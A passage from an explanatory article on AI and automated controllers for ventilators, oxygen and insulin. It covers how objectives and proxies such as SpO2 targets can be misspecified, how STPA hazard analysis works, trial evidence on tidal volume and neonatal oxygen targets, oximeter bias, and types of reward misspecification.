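# AI control of life-critical equipment: setting objectives that serve the patient and checking them before use

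## Which equipment AI controls, and where its objective is set

Life-critical equipment keeps people alive, and can kill them when it goes wrong. In a hospital, it includes ventilators, the oxygen supply and insulin pumps. For most of the history of these machines, a doctor or nurse chose every setting. Automatic controllers now choose some settings many times an hour without waiting for anyone, and researchers are training AI systems on patient records to choose more. Engineers have proposed similar methods for the oxygen, power and building systems that wards depend on.

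Every controller has an objective, which is what its designers built it to achieve. It may be a target range, a reward score or an instruction. The equipment is meant to serve patient welfare, which means survival, freedom from injury and disability, comfort, and treatment in line with the patient's wishes. No sensor measures patient welfare, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. An objective is misspecified if it omits, misweights or mismeasures something it should account for. A controller can follow a misspecified objective with no fault in its hardware or software, so testing the machine alone will not find the problem.

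### What a ventilator does

A ventilator pushes gas into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe, and lets it out. It has to get oxygen into the blood and carbon dioxide out. Clinicians control carbon dioxide mainly through the volume of gas in each breath, called the tidal volume, and the number of breaths per minute. Multiplying the two gives the minute volume. Clinicians usually state tidal volume per kilogram of predicted body weight, which they calculate from sex and height because gaining weight does not enlarge the lungs.

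The patient's blood oxygen level depends mainly on two other settings. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%. PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath, which helps stop the small air sacs from collapsing. SpO2, by contrast, is a reading of the blood's oxygen saturation, which a pulse oximeter estimates by shining light through the skin.

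All of these can do harm. Ventilation can injure both the lungs and the breathing muscles, though *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022) notes that a low tidal volume and sufficient PEEP may prevent some of the lung injury. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* explains that too much oxygen can damage tissue and too little can make organs fail. The right settings also change with the patient's condition, and busy staff often miss them. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS*, a trial protocol from July 2026, cites an observational study in which only 19% of patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation that stiffens the lungs, received a tidal volume of 6 ml/kg or less.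 Much of the case for automation is that patients often don't get the settings clinicians agree on.

### Feedback control and reinforcement learning

In closed-loop control, a device measures the patient and adjusts treatment without waiting for a person. Oxygen control for newborn babies is about the simplest medical example. Williams, Ascherl and colleagues (2025), in *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*, describe commercially available systems in which a skin probe reads SpO2 continuously and an algorithm in the ventilator alters FiO2 to keep the reading inside a chosen range. The value or range that the controller tries to maintain is its set-point. In the textbook version, the controller subtracts the reading from the set-point to get an error, then acts in proportion to it:

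$$\text{change in FiO}_2 = K \times (\text{target SpO}_2 - \text{measured SpO}_2)$$

Suppose the target is 94%, the reading is 90% and K, the gain, is 0.5. The controller adds 2 percentage points of oxygen, waits for the blood to respond, and measures again. A larger K corrects faster but can overshoot, because oxygen takes time to travel from the lungs to the probe site. Commercial algorithms are more elaborate but run the same cycle of measuring, comparing and adjusting.

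Williams and colleagues report that, in randomised comparisons with manual adjustment, babies under automatic control had fewer prolonged episodes of low oxygen and spent longer in the target range. The review also lists two weaknesses. Movement can disturb the probe and produce a falsely low reading, which makes the loop give oxygen the baby does not need. Automatic control can also hide deterioration. If the baby's lungs are failing, the loop raises FiO2 to keep SpO2 steady, so a nurse who watches only SpO2 gets no warning.

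A control loop of this kind does not have to learn. *Unveiling the Influence of AI on Advancements in Respiratory Care* notes that many automated ventilation modes are, strictly speaking, advanced feedback control rather than AI or machine learning. But the term "AI" is used loosely. For example, a CU Anschutz press release (2026) announced results from a trial in hospital patients of an "AI system" that it also describes as automated oxygen delivery.

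Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI behind most attempts to go further. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. The state *s* describes the patient at one moment. The action *a* is what the system does, such as raising PEEP. The reward *R* is a number that scores each step. A policy, π, is a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

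$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The 𝔼 stands for an average over the ways the patient might respond. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later, so it determines how much tomorrow's harm counts in today's decision. In their simulated insulin experiments, Frost and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 and ten-minute steps, so a reward 24 hours away counted for a little under a quarter of an immediate one.

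Medical researchers mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from records of past treatment, because an algorithm can't be allowed to try bad treatments on patients. The records limit what the algorithm can learn. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) divided six ventilator settings into bins, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. Clinicians had used only 1,870 of them. The data don't show the effects of the other 93%, so an algorithm may overrate them, and the team removed them from the discrete version of its policy.

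### Advice, loops and learned policies

The machine's share of the decision varies a good deal, and that share matters more for safety than whether the software counts as AI.

At the lowest level of control, the system gives advice and a clinician decides whether to follow it. *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* studied one such system at the bedside. Staff applied its advice on 88% of occasions. On 9% they made no ventilator changes within two hours, and on 3% they moved at least one setting in the opposite direction. The study suggests that closed-loop control, in which the system changes the settings itself, might help with the 9%, when staff may not have noticed the advice. That is reasonable, but it would also prevent clinicians from overriding the advice as they did in the 3%. A clinician who does so may be mistaken or may have noticed something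 the objective leaves out, and under full automation nobody would see that disagreement.

The next degree of control is a loop that holds a clinician's set-point. The clinician sets a target range for SpO2, say 92% to 96%, and the machine adjusts the oxygen to keep SpO2 within it. Hospitals now use such loops for newborns' oxygen and for adult ventilation.

A learned policy goes further and chooses the settings itself. Its reward function replaces the setting or set-point that a clinician would otherwise supply. For ventilators, such policies exist only in theory and in tests on databases. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five relied on retrospective evaluation alone, including all six whose titles name mechanical ventilation, and two used simulated patients. The other three reached a human trial, and they covered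 glucose control in type 2 diabetes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery.

Newer and larger ventilator projects have not changed this. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes EZ-Vent, whose developers trained it on more than 26,000 ventilated cases and tested it on held-out records. The VentPilot study, published in October 2026, was retrospective and covered 4,296 adults. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), none of them had been assigned to VentPilot-guided treatment. *Artificial intelligence in ARDS* (Muñoz, Fernández-Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes most tools that recommend ventilator settings as proof-of-concept. EZ-Vent, VentPilot and IntelliLung all use learned policies,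 but their developers present them as advice for a clinician who still controls the ventilator.

### INTELLiVENT-ASV, a loop in use

The main working example of closed-loop ventilation is INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on intensive-care ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, describe its two controllers. One adjusts FiO2 and PEEP to reach a target SpO2. The other adjusts the pressure and rate of the breaths to reach a target for end-tidal carbon dioxide, which is the carbon dioxide in the last gas exhaled in each breath. Once the patient starts to breathe unaided, this controller targets a breathing rate instead.

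Staff enter the patient's sex and height, attach the two sensors, and pick a condition if one applies, which loads a preset. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review for intensive-care clinicians, gives the figures from a recent trial of the mode. For normal lungs, the targets are an end-tidal carbon dioxide of 35 to 45 mmHg and an SpO2 of 92 to 96%, with PEEP typically at 5 cmH2O. For ARDS, the SpO2 target is 88 to 94%, the minute volume is about 120% of the usual figure, and automatic PEEP is higher, at 8 to 16 cmH2O. Patients with chronic hypercapnia, whose carbon dioxide is persistently high, have a carbon dioxide target of 45 to 55 mmHg. For brain injury, the carbon dioxide target is stricter, at about 35 mmHg, and the SpO2 target is higher, at 95 to 99%. Staff set PEEP by hand for these last two conditions, and they can override any preset at any time.

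The mode calculates how much gas the patient needs per minute and divides it into breaths, so no one enters the size of each breath (the tidal volume). The first part of each breath fills only the windpipe and larger airways, the "dead space", where no gas exchange takes place. With a dead space of 150 ml, twelve breaths of 500 ml bring 4.2 litres a minute to the air sacs, while twenty breaths of 300 ml, the same 6 litres in total, bring only 3. Fast shallow breathing therefore needs more gas overall, and driving that gas through the airways takes work. Slow deep breathing also takes work because it stretches the lungs further. The effort is lowest somewhere in between, at a point given by formulas named after the physiologists Otis and Mead. *Capnography and Pulse Oximetry Improve Fast Track Extubation* explains that the parent mode, ASV, measures the stretchiness and resistance of the patient's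 lungs over the first five breaths and feeds the results into the Otis equation.

The results differ by type of lung, as they should. Among patients who were not breathing for themselves, Arnal and colleagues recorded a median of 17 breaths a minute at 8.1 ml/kg for normal lungs. In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, where narrowed airways empty slowly, the medians were 13 breaths a minute and 9.9 ml/kg. That volume is well above the 6 to 8 ml/kg that the trial in The Bottom Line's review prescribed for conventional ventilation. The medians come from a 2013 paper and an early version of the software, but they show that "least work" is itself a proxy. It usually leads to gentle breaths, but it does not measure injury.

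### The three levels of an objective

With INTELLiVENT-ASV, someone sets the objective in three places. The first is the outcome sought, which is that the patient leaves intensive care alive, with lungs and brain intact. The second is the target chosen to achieve that outcome, such as an SpO2 of 92 to 96%. The third is the error the control loop reduces, which is the gap between the target and the sensor reading. Each can be wrong even when everything that depends on it works perfectly.

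End-tidal carbon dioxide normally tracks carbon dioxide in the blood, but where parts of the lung receive gas and little blood, the exhaled gas carries less of it than the blood does. In two of the 100 patients whom Arnal and colleagues studied, that discrepancy grew until the patient developed severe acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and staff turned the ventilation controller off for a day. The controller was reducing the only error it could measure, the gap between end-tidal carbon dioxide and its target. The paper nonetheless reports that no safety issues occurred, which suggests that its definition of a safety issue excluded these cases. Staff also switched off the oxygen controllers in seven patients because the SpO2 signal was poor.

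Later protocols have rules for such cases. In *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, Bernardi, Bettex and colleagues (2024) tell staff to shift the end-tidal target when it differs from the blood value by 5 mmHg or more, and to switch off automatic FiO2 and PEEP when saturation in a blood sample is more than 5% below SpO2. Botta and colleagues excluded patients from their trial if carbon monoxide poisoning or sickle cell disease made pulse oximetry unreliable.

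The target can be wrong even when the sensors are accurate. If staff leave a patient with chronic hypercapnia on the preset for normal lungs, the loop will push carbon dioxide down toward a level that may not suit that patient. Some patients fit no preset. The SpO2 range for ARDS ends at 94% and the range for brain injury begins at 95%, so no reading can meet both targets in a patient with both conditions. Better control engineering can't resolve this conflict, so a clinician has to decide which organ to favour.

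The outcome a target serves can also be wrong. Many ventilator trials count ventilator-free days, the days a patient is alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period, usually 28 days. Under the definition that Botta and colleagues use, a patient who dies in the first week scores zero, and so does one who needs the ventilator for 29 days and then goes home. A target that faithfully served this outcome would score the two results equally. The count also doesn't measure whether the patient wanted a month on a ventilator.

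A learned policy has the same three levels, but they are harder to see. The reward replaces the target, and an estimate of future reward, which the algorithm computes from old records, replaces the error. IntelliLung's policy takes 26 variables as input, and its reward depends on ventilator-free days and on keeping vital signs in safe ranges, so a clinician at the bedside has no single set-point to question.

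### Verification and validation

This calls for two kinds of checking, which engineers call verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification. For an oxygen loop, that means feeding it falling SpO2 readings and confirming that it raises FiO2, stops at the permitted maximum, and returns control to staff when the signal fails. Validation checks that the specification serves its purpose, which here means checking whether patients fare better when the loop does exactly what its designers specified. A controller with the wrong target can pass every verification test. Passing may even increase the risk to patients, because staff have less reason to monitor a machine that always meets its target.

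A clinical trial does not always validate a device. The main endpoint in the protocol from Bernardi and colleagues is the share of time a patient spends in "optimal", "acceptable" and "critical" zones, defined by tidal volume, airway pressure, end-tidal carbon dioxide and SpO2. INTELLiVENT-ASV uses two of those readings as inputs and sets the breaths that determine the other two. A good score would show that the mode keeps these readings in range in real patients, which is useful but closer to verification than to validation. The trial that The Bottom Line reviews used ventilator-free days as its main endpoint, and the mode did no better on that measure than well-managed conventional ventilation.

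## Listing what the patient needs before choosing a target

Validation compares a specification with its purpose, so someone first has to write the purpose down. It is safer to start by listing the ways the patient could be harmed, then check whether the proposed target accounts for each one. If designers start with the sensor instead, they may adopt whatever it measures as the target. A pulse oximeter, for example, gives a continuous reading with a healthy range. If designers make that range the target, they exclude any harm the oximeter cannot detect before deciding whether it matters.

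### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for making such a list. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) divides it into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to losses.

Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for parts that break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was supposed to shut down the engines on touchdown. Unfolding the landing legs set off the touchdown sensors. The software requirements did not mention this, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The two acidosis cases in the study by Arnal and colleagues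 were accidents of the same kind.

The handbook's definitions fit medical equipment with little change. A loss is any harm that the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough, and it should be something the designers can control. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The context is essential, because engineers would simply leave out an action that was always unsafe. There are four ways for an action to be unsafe:

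- The controller does not take it when the patient needs it.
- The controller takes it when it does harm.
- The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

The analyst turns each unsafe action into a rule for the controller, then works backwards to find what could cause the controller to break the rule.

Leveson writes that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. This is weak evidence, because she is one of the method's developers and the handbook refers readers to presentations at its own workshops for details. The more modest advantage that matters here is that STPA starts from losses, before anyone has chosen a sensor or a target. It also works for software that learns. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to three machine-learning systems, one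 of which used reinforcement learning.

### An oxygen controller, worked through

Take a loop that reads SpO2, adjusts FiO2 to keep the reading in range, and can alert staff. A list of losses for its patients might run as follows:

- L1: death
- L2: lasting injury from too little oxygen, for example to the brain
- L3: lasting injury from too much oxygen, for example to the lungs or to a preterm baby's eyes
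- L4: breathlessness, pain or fear
- L5: treatment that the patient does not want

Four hazards lead to these losses. The blood may carry too little oxygen (H1, leading to L1 and L2). The patient may receive more oxygen than necessary (H2, leading to L3). The lungs may be failing without the staff knowing (H3, leading to L1 and L2). The patient may be suffering, or receiving unwanted treatment, without the staff knowing (H4, leading to L4 and L5). The table lists some unsafe control actions, and the last column gives the result of checking each one against the proposed target.

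| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard | Would an SpO2 target register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not taken | Does not raise FiO2 while true saturation is too low | H1 | Only if the probe is accurate |
| Not taken | Does not alert staff while the patient struggles for breath | H4 | No, SpO2 can be normal |
| Taken when harmful | Raises FiO2 while true saturation is already sufficient | H2 | Only if the probe is accurate |
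| Too late | Lowers FiO2 too long after a dip in saturation has ended | H2 | Yes, as time above the range |
| Kept up too long | Goes on raising FiO2 for hours as the lungs fail, without alerting staff | H3 | No, SpO2 stays in range |

The target reliably registers one of the five. Two others depend on the probe, and they appear in the table only because the handbook requires the analyst to describe the patient's actual state, not the controller's estimate of it. An analyst who wrote "does not raise FiO2 while SpO2 is low" would never have considered a probe that reads too high.

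The last row leads to a rule that the controller must alert staff once it has raised FiO2 by more than a stated amount within a stated time. Clinicians have to supply both numbers. A saturation alarm would not do the same job, because it may come late when the lungs are failing slowly. Bachman, Onland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Frequency and duration of extreme hypoxemic and hyperoxemic episodes* that, under automatic control, a saturation alarm means that changing the oxygen has not solved the problem.

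STPA does not guarantee a good list. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applied the method to a radiotherapy system that adapts treatment in real time. The four losses it listed were harm to the patient from treatment, other harm to patients, staff or visitors, damage to equipment, and damage to the department's reputation. One of the hazards was that adapting the treatment would not improve outcomes or quality of life, and the analysts linked it only to the department's reputation. No other loss on the list fit better, because the list covered harm from treatment but not the failure to benefit from it. Writing the losses in terms of what patients want from treatment, such as survival, function and comfort, would have avoided the problem.

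### Better oxygenation, more deaths

A target can also fail when the sensor is accurate and the quantity is clearly important. The best-known example comes from a trial of tidal volumes by the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals. Clinicians then usually ventilated patients with ARDS at 10 to 15 ml/kg and aimed for adequate oxygen and normal carbon dioxide. In the trial, reported in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), investigators randomly assigned patients to start at 12 or 6 ml/kg. They stopped the trial after 861 patients because fewer were dying at the lower volume. Mortality was 31.0% at 6 ml/kg and 39.8% at 12 ml/kg, or about one death fewer for every 11 patients.

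Early oxygenation was better in the 12 ml/kg group, even though more of those patients died. The usual measure is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by FiO2, which is higher when the lungs take up oxygen well. On the first day it averaged 158 mmHg in the 6 ml/kg group and 176 mmHg in the 12 ml/kg group. Relias Media's *Ventilation with Lower Tidal Volume Reduces ARDS Mortality* also notes that patients given the smaller breaths needed more oxygen and more PEEP on days 1 and 3. A controller built to maximise early oxygenation or minimise the oxygen supplied would therefore have favoured 12 ml/kg.

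Wiedemann and Arroliga, two of the investigators, report further results in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome* that show how many plausible measures would have missed the difference.

| Measure | 6 ml/kg | 12 ml/kg | Setting it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial oxygen pressure divided by FiO2, day 1 | 158 mmHg | 176 mmHg | 12 ml/kg |
| Carbon dioxide in arterial blood | 40–45 mmHg | 35–40 mmHg | Neither |
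| Collapsed lung from leaking air | No difference | No difference | Neither |
| Days on the ventilator | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Mean plateau pressure, days 1–3 | 25 cmH2O | 33 cmH2O | 6 ml/kg |
| Mean ventilator-free days | 12 | 10 | 6 ml/kg |
| Deaths | 31.0% | 39.8% | 6 ml/kg |

A designer who had added the accepted safety limit on plateau pressure to an oxygenation target would still have let most of the harm through, even though plateau pressure looks like the exception among the early measures. Plateau pressure is the pressure in the airway during a pause at the end of an inward breath. Wiedemann and Arroliga say that before the trial, most investigators considered any plateau pressure below 35 cmH2O safe. The average in the 12 ml/kg group was within that limit.

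This happens because ARDS damages the lungs unevenly, so a large breath overstretches the parts that still work. The overstretched tissue releases inflammatory substances, which travel in the blood and injure other organs. Wiedemann and Arroliga attribute only about 16% of ARDS deaths to respiratory failure itself. Good oxygenation on day 1 is therefore a poor predictor of how well the kidneys will work on day 10.

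This evidence does not show that 6 ml/kg is a safe target for every patient. *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence-Based* objects that the trial compared only two volumes, and that the larger one was somewhat above normal practice. If so, the trial showed only that 12 ml/kg is harmful. The benefit of smaller breaths may also vary between patients, but the evidence conflicts. *Interaction between low tidal volume ventilation strategy and severity* divided the patients by how well their lungs took up oxygen. In the better group, small breaths cut deaths from 39.5% to 22.4%. In the worse group, deaths fell from 40.8% to 37.1%, which could be chance. Wiedemann and Arroliga divided a subset of patients by the stiffness of their lungs and found the larger benefit in the sicker group, where deaths fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Results from subgroups chosen after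 a trial often conflict like this. They are a reason to let clinicians adjust the target, but they do not justify a controller that gives sicker patients larger breaths.

### Trading deaths against eye disease

In the tidal volume trial, one setting was better on the outcomes that mattered most. In preterm babies, however, changing the oxygen target reduces one serious harm and increases another.

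*Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype* traces the problem to the 1940s, when new incubators could supply high levels of oxygen for long periods. More small babies survived, but many went blind from retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the eye. A randomised study then found that restricting oxygen halved the rate of the disease, while mortality was almost the same (22% and 21%). Hospitals restricted oxygen for years afterwards. A later estimate put the toll at 16 deaths for every case of blindness prevented.

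That estimate is open to dispute. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* cites a meta-analysis of five early trials in which restricting oxygen reduced eye disease without increasing deaths. The review adds that these trials predate continuous pulse oximetry, so nobody knows what saturations the babies had.

Better evidence came from five trials that researchers planned together in 2003 so that they could pool the results. *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn* describes how the trials randomly assigned 4,965 babies born before 28 weeks, within a day of birth, to an SpO2 target of either 85–89% or 91–95%. In the pooled data, 19.9% of babies in the lower-target group died, compared with 17.1% in the higher-target group. Severe necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of the bowel dies, affected 9.2% of the lower-target group and 6.9% of the higher. But fewer babies needed treatment for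 retinopathy, an eye disease, at the lower target (10.9%) than at the higher (14.9%).

Per 1,000 babies, the lower target meant about 28 more deaths and 23 more cases of severe bowel disease, but 40 fewer eye treatments. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* reports that babies on the lower target were about a fifth less likely to be on extra oxygen at 36 weeks, a sign of less lung damage. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 50 extra deaths per 1,000.

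The main outcome of the pooled analysis was death or major disability at 18 to 24 months, and it did not differ significantly between the groups (relative risk 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.09). A controller scored on that outcome would have scored about the same with either range. Counting deaths and disabilities together treats them as equally bad, and here it hid a difference in deaths that most people would want to know about.

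*Retinopathy of prematurity* compares the individual trials, whose results also varied a good deal. In the American trial, 8.6% of babies at the lower target had severe eye disease and 19.9% died, compared with 17.9% and 16.2% at the higher target. In the Canadian-led trial, neither outcome differed much between the targets. Eye disease that needs treatment is also a proxy for lost sight. In the British, Australian and New Zealand trials, according to *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity*, more babies at the higher target needed treatment, but blindness rates did not differ significantly. This weakens the case for the lower target, because treatment seems to have prevented much of the blindness that the lower target was meant to avoid.

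A range also leaves out how far and how long the baby's SpO2 strays from it. Among the 58 babies whom Bachman and colleagues studied, manual and automatic control would look equal if judged only by median SpO2, which was 91% under both, but the babies spent 3.8% of the time below 80% under manual control and 2.1% under automatic control.

The right range for adults is no clearer. A trial summarised by CMA Joule, a Canadian medical publisher, kept ventilated patients at an SpO2 of either 88–92% or at least 96%. The investigators planned to enrol 850 patients but stopped after 205 because of safety concerns. Deaths at 28 days were higher in the low-oxygen group, though the difference could be due to chance. INTELLiVENT-ASV's range for ARDS, 88–94%, includes all of that low range. As for the risks of too much oxygen, *Hyperoxemia and excess oxygen use in early acute respiratory distress syndrome*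 found no independent link between high FiO2 and death, but an earlier analysis of ARDS Network patients did find one for oxygen above target. Because the evidence is thin, a designer who picks a range for these patients should record the choice as a judgement.

### When the probe reads high

All of these ranges rely on an accurate reading. A pulse oximeter compares how much red and infrared light passes through the skin, then converts the result to a saturation using measurements from volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so if few of the volunteers had dark skin, the conversion can be wrong for patients with dark skin.

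Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. Among readings of 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The study used race from hospital records and did not measure skin colour, so it shows the size of the problem better than the cause. INTELLiVENT-ASV uses the same 92% to 96% range for normal lungs, so a controller with that target would treat all of these readings as on target, including those where the true saturation was below 88%.

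Suppose a probe reads 7 points too high on one patient, and the controller has a set-point of 94% and a gain of 0.5. When the patient's true saturation is 87%, the probe reads 94%, and the controller computes:

$$\text{change in FiO}_2 = 0.5 \times (94 - 94) = 0$$

With an accurate probe, the controller would have added 3.5 percentage points of oxygen. If the patient gets worse, the controller responds only until the reading returns to 94%, so it keeps bringing the patient back to a true saturation of 87%. A low-saturation alarm set at 88% will not sound until the true saturation falls to 81%.

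Precise control can make this worse. A busy nurse might leave the same patient at a reading of 98%, when the true saturation is 91%. The controller treats 98% as too high and lowers the oxygen until the true saturation is 87%. Under manual control, a little excess oxygen often compensates for the probe's error, but a good controller removes that excess.

Raising the target for everyone would give too much oxygen to patients whose probes are accurate. Raising it for all Black patients would cause a similar problem, since most of their readings in the study did not hide a saturation below 88%. A better remedy is to compare each patient's probe reading with a blood sample and shift that patient's target by the difference. The POSITiVE II protocol already has staff do this for carbon dioxide. The correction can go out of date between samples, so the controller should also have a limit on how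 long it may run without a new sample.

Oximeters can also be inaccurate in newborns. Williams and colleagues describe a comparison of 27,237 paired readings from infants, in which oximeters failed to meet international accuracy standards at saturations below 91%. The lower target range in the preterm trials, 85–89%, is entirely below that threshold. Fetal haemoglobin, which binds oxygen differently from the adult form, may account for some of the error.

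In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance proposing that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from at least 10 people in its 2013 guidance. Stricter tests for new devices don't correct the probes already on wards, so the team installing a controller has to find out how its own probes perform.

### Breathlessness, sedation and the patient's wishes

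Some losses, most clearly breathlessness, have no sensor. Wiedemann and Arroliga explain that staff in the ARDS Network trial could raise the tidal volume from 6 to 7 or 8 ml/kg for a patient with severe breathlessness, as long as plateau pressure did not exceed 30 cmH2O. The lower mortality therefore came from a protocol in which bedside staff could notice distress and act on it. A controller with a fixed limit of 6 ml/kg would be stricter than the treatment the trial tested.

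Breathing rate is a poor substitute for asking patients whether they are in distress. Fast breathing can be a sign of distress, but the protocol also raised the rate for patients on small breaths to clear carbon dioxide. They averaged about 28 breaths a minute, compared with 18 in the other group. A controller that treated 28 as a sign of distress would raise the alarm for patients who were doing well, but it would miss patients who were suffering if it treated that rate as normal.

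Staff can also relieve breathlessness with sedation, which steadies the volumes and pressures on the monitor because a sedated patient does not fight the ventilator. Records usually include the doses, but they cannot show whether the patient was comfortable or merely unable to complain. Researchers have suggested that small breaths may increase the need for sedation and the risk of delirium. A controller that cannot give sedatives can still lead to more sedation. If its settings are uncomfortable, staff sedate the patient, the readings improve, and the settings look successful in the record. An algorithm that learns from such records will learn to repeat those settings.

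The patient's wishes are harder still to find in data. A record may contain an order not to resuscitate or a note of a conversation with the family, but it seldom includes how long the patient would accept being on a ventilator or how much disability they would tolerate. The duration of treatment is not a substitute for these wishes. Wiedemann and Arroliga warn against basing a decision to withdraw life support on duration alone, since time on the ventilator did not predict death.

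The designers can find a way to measure each loss that has no sensor, assign a person to watch for it, or exclude it. Some ventilated patients, for example, are awake enough to rate their breathlessness on a simple scale. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document any loss they exclude, which at least lets a later reviewer see the gap. Relying on a clinician is also a control measure, and it can fail. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists some of the ways, including incomplete feedback and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports. Relying on a nurse to notice a loss is adequate only if the nurse has the time, the information and a reason to look.

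### Who settles the trade-offs

Someone also has to decide how much each loss counts, because any target implies a weighting even if nobody chose it openly. Based on the pooled figures, choosing a target of 85–89% for preterm babies means accepting about seven extra deaths for every ten eye treatments avoided. Few people would agree to that if asked, but an engineer could enter the range in a settings file without knowing about the trade-off.

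The *STPA Handbook* requires stakeholders to name the losses before the analysis begins and allows them to rank the list. It is less definite about who the stakeholders are, and mentions management, government regulations and customers as possible sources. A ranking is not enough for a choice like the one above. Almost everyone ranks death as worse than eye disease, but a designer needs to know how many cases of eye disease would have to be prevented to justify one additional death.

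Specialists often draw up this list. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an analysis by four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses. The team also asked radiation oncologists and therapists for their concerns. These people are well placed to find out how a machine can go wrong, but their expertise does not extend to how bad it is for a patient to lose their sight.

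A standard oxygen saturation range would have advantages, since staff make fewer mistakes with a familiar target and a professional body can weigh all the trials. But experts still disagree on what the range should be for preterm babies. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* reports that some authors favour 88–92%, with an upper alarm at 96%. The pooled trials tested two other ranges, and this one is a compromise between them. The best target may also depend on the hospital. Willgerodt, Bührer and colleagues (2023), in *Similar adverse outcome rates with high or low oxygen saturation targets*, studied an area where few such babies die and found that the choice of target made little difference.

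The case for involving patients and families is that they live with the result. Two couples given the same figures might reasonably weigh the risk of disability differently. But the staff have to set the target within hours of the birth, when parents can't be expected to study confidence intervals, and the figures are averages that may not apply to their baby.

These positions conflict less if the decision has two stages. A group that includes clinicians, former patients and parents can choose the default range well in advance, using published estimates of each harm, and should record the weight it gave each one. The clinician at the bedside can then change the range after talking to the patient or family. For this to work, the manufacturer has to leave the range adjustable and have the device record who changed it and why.

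Some items on the list should not be weighed against the others. If a competent adult refuses further ventilation, no number of expected ventilator-free days outweighs that refusal. Designers should treat the refusal as a limit on what the controller may do, and let staff enter it with immediate effect.

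## How optimising a plausible measure can harm the patient

Once people have agreed how much each harm counts, someone has to express that agreement as a score. Optimising a policy for that score will then select whatever behaviour scores highest. Simulated insulin control is useful for studying how this goes wrong, because researchers can calculate both the score the controller optimises and the score they care about without hurting any patients.

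People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to get it from injections or a pump. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to fits, unconsciousness and death. Too little lets glucose rise, which can also be fatal.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards into three types. The first is misweighting, where the reward contains the right things in the wrong proportions. For example, a reward for a preterm baby's oxygen controller could count both deaths and eye disease, but weight eye disease so heavily that the controller settles on the oxygen range with more deaths.

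In the second type, called ontological, the reward measures something other than the intended goal but is meant to capture the same idea. Using early oxygenation as the reward would have been a mistake of this kind in the ARDS Network trial, because it was better in the group that had more deaths.

The third type is wrong scope, where the reward measures the right thing over too short a time or too small an area. If developers scored an insulin controller only on daytime glucose readings, it could push glucose too low every night without lowering its score.

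The types overlap. Leaving a harm out of a reward arguably gives it a weight of zero, yet Pan and colleagues class a pandemic reward that ignores political cost as ontological. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Designers need to discuss values to correct wrong weights, find evidence that the measure tracks the outcome to correct a wrong concept, and measure more to correct wrong scope. None of the three types covers a sensor that misreads, like the pulse oximeters in the last section, so designers have to check for that separately.

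### More capable controllers, lower true reward

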